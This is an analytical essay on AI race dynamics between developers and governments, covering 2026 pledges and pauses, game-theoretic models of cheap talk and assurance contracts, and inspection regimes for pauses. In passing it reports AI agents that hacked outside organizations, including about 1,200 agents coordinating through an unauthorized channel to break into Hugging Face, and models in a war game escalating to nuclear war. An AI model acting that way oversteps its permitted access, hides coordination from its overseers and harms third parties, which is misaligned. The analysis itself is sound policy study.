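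Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a feature that simulates accidents replaced it with all-out war. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, so its opponent could not distinguish it from a deliberate attack. None of the models made a concession, even when losing. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 7 percent of all choices.

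## What AI developers have said and done about slowing if rivals slow

AI companies have revealed something about their thresholds through their leaders' statements, the conditions in their written policies, and what they have given up by holding back. Statements are the weakest evidence, since a company that meant to race regardless could also say that everyone should slow down. A written condition is somewhat stronger, because others can hold the company to it. A delay in which a company loses sales or part of its lead is stronger still, though the company may have delayed for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

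### Promises to slow if others do

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

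The letter's signers wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and their signatures do not bind their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A company that learns its rivals' scientists are uneasy may become less certain that those rivals will race.

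At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei, also at Davos, said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident they could work it out.

A developer that will hold back only if nobody else races has a threshold barely above zero. If its promise is sincere, it differs from an unconditional builder, but a single rival that keeps racing releases it from the promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

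*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. The first of its three steps was to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, so it accepted more scrutiny but did not commit to slowing down without its rivals.

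*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In these replies, none of the three said how much his company would slow down or how many rivals would have to join it.

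Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk's position was narrower than his first reply suggested. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Rivals might mistake withheld capabilities for a slowdown, because they can see releases but not internal research.

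The news outlet ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he meant that each company should decide for itself whether to slow down, rivals' restraint may affect Meta's pace less than it affects Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a wish for assurance fits a stag hunt better, because assurance would not change either company's choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

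### Pausing and pacing

A company can have one threshold for slowing down and a quite different one for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

Only the first of these reasons depends on what rivals do. The other two would still apply if every rival stopped, so Anthropic might be an unconditional builder with respect to a full pause. The blogger Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say outright whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone.

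Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. It would then be a holdout because of its own view of the danger, not its rivals' restraint. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time and then stop.

China is the main constraint on how much US companies can slow down. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that they can slow only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. An agreement with China could ease that constraint. ABC News reports that Amodei also discusses an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to Cold War caps on missiles. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, but he expects such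 a deal to be harder to reach than one on banning dangerous uses or testing models before release.

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability levels. They argue that without shared standards, the more cautious companies end up at a competitive disadvantage.

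They also complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In the threshold model, this means OpenAI cannot observe p. Under these conditions, even a company with a fairly high threshold may race if it assumes most of its rivals are racing.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested defining a common limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic version of the measure, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative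 capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

A promise like this would be more specific than a general endorsement of pacing, but rivals would first have to agree on the measurement. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, the small units a model predicts one at a time. This lowers their perplexity per token and would make them seem closer to the limit than they are. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) adds that improvements after the first stage of training can raise a model's capability without changing the score. Neither the original post nor the press coverage that The Vanguard USA checked mentions another developer agreeing to the plan.

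Pachocki's earlier position was less conditional. Exame reports that in a September 6 essay he supported voluntary slowdowns until the labs had common safety standards. On that view, a company should slow down before its rivals agree to do the same.

### Conditions in written policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

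A pause that depends on having a lead is different from one that depends on rivals' restraint. Under the rule Semafor describes, Anthropic could pause while every rival raced if it was far enough ahead, and it could continue after its rivals had slowed if they were still close behind. The rule resembles the last-round example from the AI race experiment, in which only a comfortable lead made a player a holdout.

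Other companies have said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether similar organizations adopted them.

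These clauses are useful evidence because the companies wrote them before the situations they describe arose. They show that both expected a rival's carelessness to make their own caution less worthwhile, as it would if their choices were strategic complements. One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, but Google DeepMind's does not specify how many others would have to adopt similar protocols. Neither clause covers speed, so a company could still race while keeping all its safeguards.

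The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but less demanding. President Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and a company could comply with all of them while developing at full speed.

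### What companies have given up

OpenAI has paused some of its work at least twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Altman and Brockman say this pause came "at a real competitive cost." According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

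Publishing the perplexity scores also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the scores show competitors how far it has progressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, acknowledges this disadvantage and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has announced is delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It moved the start for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei calls the delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

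UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. But smaller-scale internal research continues and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic is also testing a rule requiring a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

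Neither company stopped competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. It has since held back general release of some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. These releases are weak evidence that either company was racing at the time, because it would have trained the models earlier, but they do show that Hassabis's endorsement did not stop Google from releasing new models.

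Anthropic's delay is also small compared with its recent acceleration. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old speed.

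A company that holds back while most of its rivals race would normally have a high threshold. But d, the loss from being left behind, is much smaller for a pause of six weeks than for a pause of a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they will give up weeks of work without a promise from their rivals, but not whether they would give up a year without one either.

OpenAI paused in September, and by October 26 Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining. That order alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was following OpenAI. Anthropic may have felt safer waiting because OpenAI had paused, but Amodei attributes the delay to the company's own standards. Altman did explicitly promise to match what Anthropic had done on evaluators. That step was much less burdensome than a delay, and Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both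 have intellectual property to protect.

Amodei thinks this kind of matching is common. He calls it a "Race to the Top" and says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy therefore encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices.

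### China and the two governments

No leading Chinese developer is known to have made a similar promise to slow down, and Berkowitz found no comparable alarm in China in September. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the Chinese company because the documentation for its V3.2 model mentioned no safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, but Transformer argued that the lack of transparency strengthened the case for US companies to race and cut corners, since dangerous models might exist whatever US companies did.

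Chinese developers might slow down if US developers do, even without deciding to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind US labs, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow by learning from US models' outputs, copying methods that US labs have already shown to work, and recreating training materials more cheaply. If US labs held back new models for longer, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same.

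This effect is separate from any Chinese threshold, because followers would slow down even if they wanted to race. It also loosens Amodei's condition that a slowdown must fit within the US lead. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, which he puts at six to 12 months. He wants Congress to require 60- to 90-day waits before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers kept their current speed, but ChinaTalk's estimates suggest they would slow down.

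Trump has rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins." Taken literally, this means the US government would keep building AI no matter what its rival did. The White House has nonetheless taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may reduce misunderstandings but does not limit how fast either side develops AI.

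The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reading is plausible because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, he also supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As with Churchill's naval holiday, a country that is behind can refuse a joint slowdown because the slowdown would preserve the leader's advantage, whether or not that country would build regardless of what its rival did. The two governments' statements are therefore weak evidence of what either would do if the other offered to slow down on equal terms.

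| Participant | Stated condition or position | Costly act | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace within the US lead over China; stop if safe AI seems impossible | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Whether it would wait much longer if its US rivals did not |
| OpenAI | Shared limits, so that cautious companies do not fall behind | Paused training; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; published perplexity scores | Whether it would have paused without its security incidents |
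| Google DeepMind | Hassabis would support a pause that everyone joined | No comparable pause known | Whether it would follow if only some rivals paused |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed pacing but expects research to continue | None known | Whether it would slow research as well as releases |
| Meta | Zuckerberg sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed a Muse model | Whether its rivals' conduct affected the delay |
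| Chinese developers | None known | None known | Whether they would choose to slow or only have less to copy |
| US government | Trump rejects a slowdown | None known | Whether a Chinese offer would change his position |
| Chinese government | State media reject Amodei's proposal | None known | Whether it would accept limits while chip controls remain |

### Other explanations for the pauses

Skeptics think Anthropic's caution is good for business. The company's shares began trading on November 19, after a record $81 billion public offering. Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days later, and WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Tech Trenches argues that investors plainly did not see the delay as a cost, but admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

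In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after the leaders called for a slowdown, according to Martin, who also notes that Altman put off OpenAI's public offering because of safety concerns. If caution does attract investors or customers, a company gives up less by waiting, so its delay is weaker evidence of what it would do when it had more to lose by waiting.

Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its prospectus, which makes the November announcement less newsworthy. It also makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blogger accepts that there was some delay.

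Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In September 2026 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their calls for a slowdown would otherwise look like another attempt at regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that only large labs can afford the lawyers such rules would require.

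Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, responded to the earlier accusation by saying that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern. Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But rules that bind everyone can still favor the companies best able to comply with them.

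Calling for regulation doesn't show which of these motives a company has. A company seeking protection from competitors would want a binding rule, and so would one that was willing to slow down but afraid to do it alone. Sacks's challenge is a better test because it requires a sacrifice that only the second company would have a reason to make. Anthropic's delay partly meets the challenge, though the company alone decides when the delay ends.

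The companies may also have paused because incidents forced them to, not because they were concerned about the race. OpenAI's pauses followed an attack in July in which its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Exame reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 took part in the attack. In the threshold model, such an incident raises a developer's estimate of the danger, which makes racing less attractive. The developer may then hold back no matter how many rivals are racing, and start again once it has fixed the problem. A pause for this reason is not evidence that the company would slow down if a rival did.

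Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay. But he cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown in September, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic had itself disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organizations.

Incidents alone do not explain which companies paused. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google still went on to release its Gemini 4 models that autumn. It may have been less worried about the danger or more worried about falling behind. It may also have thought its incident was much less serious than OpenAI's, because Gemini used guessed or exposed passwords while OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of agents working together.

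## How a cascade can be prevented or reversed

A cascade continues only while each new builder prompts another to build. A remedy can stop it by opening a gap between thresholds, by giving participants reason to expect their rivals to build less, or by letting several of them hold back together instead of one at a time.

### Talk

Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem shows that cheap talk can make an arms race unlikely when it would otherwise be certain. This holds even though every player in their game wants its rival to hold back, whatever the player itself plans to do, so an aggressor has an incentive to sound peaceful.

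Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the multiplier condition holds, a race is still certain under the obvious arrangement, in which players with costs below some cutoff say "Hawk" and all others say "Dove", wherever the cutoff is set. A "Hawk" message would reveal a strong inclination to build and lead the rival to arm, so the toughest players would rather say "Dove".

In the arrangement that works, the very tough players and the normal players both say "Dove", and only the fairly tough players say "Hawk". The very tough players have the lowest costs and include all the unconditional builders. The normal players have the highest costs, and the fairly tough players' costs lie in between.

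| Messages | What the players then do |
|---|---|
| Both say Hawk | Neither builds |
| One says Hawk, the other Dove | Both build |
| Both say Dove | Very tough players build, normal players hold back |

If both players send the message "Hawk", both can hold back, because each now knows that the other is not an unconditional builder. If their messages differ, each expects the other to build and so builds too.

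The earlier uniform example, with d = 1, μ = 0.05 and costs between 0 and 0.8, shows why two players who send dovish messages can often trust each other. Everyone builds if the players cannot talk. When they can, Baliga and Sjöström's equations classify 18 percent of players as very tough (costs below 0.146), 21 percent as fairly tough (costs from 0.146 to 0.313) and 61 percent as normal (costs above 0.313). After two dovish messages, each player knows that its rival is not fairly tough, which leaves a 23 percent chance that the rival is very tough and will build. That risk justifies building only at costs up to 0.27. Normal players all have higher costs, so they do not build.

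The next table gives the expected payoffs of three players in this example. A sincere dove is one that builds only if its rival says Hawk.

| Player's cost | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then build anyway | Be a sincere dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very tough) | −0.08 | **−0.07** | −0.20 |
| 0.25 (fairly tough) | **−0.20** | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| 0.60 (normal) | −0.47 | −0.57 | **−0.31** |

A very tough player mainly wants its rival to hold back, so it says Dove, because the rival then holds back 61 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent if it says Hawk. A fairly tough player cares more about not being left behind, so it says Hawk, which guarantees that it ends up doing the same as its rival. If a normal player said Hawk, it would end up in a race 79 percent of the time, so it prefers to say Dove and hold back, accepting an 18 percent chance of being left behind.

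Theorem 2 shows that the chance of restraint can be arbitrarily close to certainty if unconditional builders are rare enough, though in the uniform example they have to be very rare.

| Unconditional builders | Neither player builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 41% | 22% | 36% |
| 1.25% | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.125% | 85% | 11% | 4% |

This arrangement fails if unconditional builders make up more than about 7.6 percent of possible rivals. Even when such builders are rare, players may ignore each other's messages, and then the race goes ahead. Baliga and Sjöström also find a worse equilibrium with the same pattern of messages, in which both players hold back only about half the time, no matter how rare unconditional builders become.

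The main objection to relying on talk is that a sincere dove sometimes meets an insincere one and suffers the full loss, d. In 1935, Britain accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, and Hitler later broke it. No form of cheap talk can remove this risk, because an unconditional builder will never reveal itself. Even so, every type does better on average than if a race were certain. The normal player in the example expects to lose 0.31 instead of 0.60. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 test ban treaty.

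Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the game on 160 people, with 40 in each of four versions. Without messages, 22 of 40 people built when the multiplier condition failed and 26 when it held, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When pairs could exchange messages first, only three of 40 built in each version. About four people in each version would have earned more by building whatever their rival did, so at least one of them probably gave up money by not building when messages were allowed. But participants could write whatever they liked, so the experiment did not test whether types separate as Theorem 2 describes.

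The theorem also covers only two players, so it applies loosely at best to a field of AI developers.

### Pledges that take effect together

Pledges can help when everyone would like to stop but nobody wants to stop first. In the earlier field of six developers, suppose B's cost is 4 and A, B, C, D and E are all racing. C loses 4.6 in the race but would lose 8 if it stopped alone. The payoffs again leave out the danger from rivals' racing. Now suppose B, C, D and E can sign a pledge to hold back, which takes effect only if all four sign.

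| Developer | All five race | The pledge holds | It alone breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, with a cost of 4 | −3.6 | −2 | −2.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −2 | −3.4 |
| D | −5.6 | −2 | −4.4 |
| E | −7.6 | −2 | −6.4 |
| B, with a cost of 3 | −2.6 | −2 | −1.4 |

When B's cost is 4, the pledge needs no enforcement. A still races, but one racer is not enough to make B, C, D or E race. When B's cost is 3, B does better by breaking the pledge, and its return to racing leads C, D and E to resume racing in turn.

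B might still keep the pledge if it looked further ahead, because it would lose 2.6 once everyone was racing again. If the others all responded at the same time, breaking the pledge would benefit B only if it could race for more than half of the period it cared about before they responded. Detecting violations quickly could therefore preserve a pledge that would otherwise fail.

Economists call a promise of this kind an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. Some people may refuse to help because they fear that too few others will and their work will be wasted. Others may free-ride, refusing because they expect the dike to be built without them. With a cost of 4, B has only the first problem, a lack of assurance. With a cost of 3, it also wants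 to free-ride.

If the mayor promises to build the dike only if everyone agrees to help, nobody can expect a free ride, and even selfish townspeople can all agree in equilibrium. Tabarrok credits this result partly to *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989). AI developers are harder to bind than dike builders because they can sign a pledge and then race in secret. If the pledge in the example also required A's signature, A would sign because it loses 1.1 in the race, but it would then gain 0.5 by racing alone.

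Developers may not sign even a pledge that everyone would keep, because a developer that expects the others not to sign has nothing to gain by signing. Tabarrok's solution is to promise signers a payment if the contract fails. Suppose a government offered B, C, D and E 0.1 each for signing a pledge that then failed because not all four had signed. When B's cost is 4, each would gain at least 1.6 by signing if the other three signed and 0.1 if they didn't. Signing would be better in either case, so all four would sign and the government would pay nothing.

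Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that such bonuses have since worked in laboratory experiments, though this is Tabarrok's assessment of his own invention. The contracts are less reliable when the organizer does not know how much each participant values the outcome. In Tabarrok's example with a large group and evenly spread values, the contract most profitable for the organizer succeeds only half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also expresses doubt that they can raise much money under realistic conditions. An organizer of an AI pledge would have to know which developers' signatures it needed, and therefore something about their thresholds.

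*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a related plan in which AI developers sign agreements with the same outside auditor. If one developer's model failed the auditor's tests for dangerous capabilities, the others would also pause some of their work. Such a plan may violate antitrust law, because one company's failed test would reduce another's output. According to the paper, companies do not violate antitrust law by pausing when a law or regulation requires them to.

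A more basic objection is that developers outside the pledge will keep racing. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a freeze on developing superintelligent AI is the safest choice only if it is permanent and universal. A pledge can stop a cascade without being universal, as the example with A shows. But if the danger depends only on the leading developer and A is in the lead, the other four will have stopped racing without making anyone safer.

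Other proposals rely on governments to deal with outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects that the United States and China could together attract nearly all other countries with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and could suppress dangerous development elsewhere. This seems plausible while advanced AI needs large, conspicuous data centers, but less so if the technology becomes cheap.

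### Restraining one developer or everyone

A regulator can also prevent a race by changing the threshold of a single participant. The next table again uses the six developers, with B's cost at 3, and shows the effect of a tax or safety rule that adds to the cost of racing. The amounts are invented.

| Added cost | Racers if nobody had started | Racers if five were already racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
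| 0.6 for A only | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 for B only | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 for C only | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 for everyone | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 for everyone | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0 | 0 |

Before the race starts, a small increase in one participant's cost can prevent a cascade. Adding 0.6 to A's cost stops anyone from starting, and adding 0.7 to B's creates a gap that leaves A racing alone. The regulator has to choose the right participant, though, because adding 0.7 to D's cost would change nothing.

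Once five developers are racing, A is much harder to restrain. It would stop voluntarily only if its added cost exceeded 6.9, because stopping would now leave it behind four rivals. Adding a cost of 0.9 for every developer works better because E is already close to stopping. When E stops, D has less reason to continue, and the developers stop one after another, back to A. The regulator also does not need to know anyone's threshold to set a uniform rule. However, the rule has to apply to every developer in the race, and a national government can usually bind only its own companies.

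*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a rule that binds only one country can backfire. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. As in Gan's model of competing labs, the race ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

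If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A cap on the leader's monthly risk would reduce the danger from its own AI but raise the overall chance of catastrophe to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up then. If the leader instead limited research to 5 percent of its computing power throughout the race and used 25 percent for safety, the chance would fall to 41 percent.

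Slowing the follower would give the leader more time. In the model, if the follower copied half as fast, it would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. These results assume that all danger ends when either country reaches the final stage, and they omit the cost of slowing the follower.

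### How long inspectors can sustain a pause

Each country in Gan's model could gain more from a joint pause than from racing, but would also gain by breaking it in secret. In the main example, the four possible outcomes have these values to a country:

- it advances secretly and its rival does not respond: 3.2
- both countries pause: 2.5
- both countries race: 1.0
- it waits while its rival advances: 0.6

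Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries are unconditional builders. Inspections change the order of moves, because a country that discovers a secret program in time can start racing again. A would-be cheat then expects 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't. If q is the chance that they do, the pause is worth keeping when

2.5 ≥ q(1.0) + (1 − q)(3.2)

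so q must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors who detect a secret program at a rate of m per month have a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of finding it within w months, where w is the time it needs to catch up. To reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w.

Gan assumes that inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monthly detection rate. Before that reduction, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a detection rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Inspections within this limit can sustain the pause only if a secret program would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

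That time keeps shrinking during the pause, because computing power doubles every six months while AI capabilities stand still. A country that cheats later therefore has more chips to do it with.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the pause after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
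| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, so the two countries would rather race.

Other assumptions move this date.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
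| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Nearly equal countries have the most difficulty beginning a pause, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of inspections would let even two such countries begin one.

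Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs rather than estimating them, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with the 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, a pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The leader's threat to resume racing is not credible until after about six months of safety research, because before then racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater advance than respond.

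The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the main calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. Even with ideal inspections, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so countries that expect each other to race may never begin the pause.

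### Inspection proposals and their limits

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a much longer pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training could happen only in audited facilities. In the model, a five-year pause would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or other improvements on the main example.

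Inspectors could also work inside companies, like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. These inspectors could tell rivals whether a company was really pacing its research. In the earlier example, such reports could remove the head start that tempts B to break the pledge.

An evaluator inside a company may miss a secret project elsewhere, but imperfect detection can still deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough, though a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Countries that cannot tolerate that risk would need better inspections and might not be willing to pay for them. Inspections can also expose military or commercial secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. Faster detection does not always help either, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop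 first.

Another difficulty is that a country could not unlearn a better algorithm once a pause ended or broke down. Computing power is the easiest input to count, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a cap on computing power. In Gan's model, catch-up time falls only because the stock of chips grows, so freezing that stock would keep it from falling. In practice, better algorithms could keep shortening the time a secret program needs, so inspectors would have to monitor research as well as hardware, or the countries could agree on an earlier restart.

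Finke also discusses proposals in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This could stop development much faster than sanctions, but it would give each signatory great power over the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. Commitments that software carries out automatically can be too easy to escape. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could agree to avoid risky activities as long as others did the same, but notes that a user could shut down an agent that had made such a commitment.

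An agreement that keeps outsiders from developing advanced AI would concentrate power in the countries that run it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI would not help it trample other countries. In the threshold model, a believable guarantee would lower d, as American protection probably did for some countries that never built nuclear weapons. If d fell from 10 to 6.5 for all six developers, B would hold back even with a cost of 3.

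Such a guarantee would also have to bind later AI systems, because a system that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that did not refuse. One possible solution is to build a system that will help develop only successors with the same guarantee. But *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that this would probably require deliberately making the system's goals hard to change, and developers may need to change them to prevent accidents.
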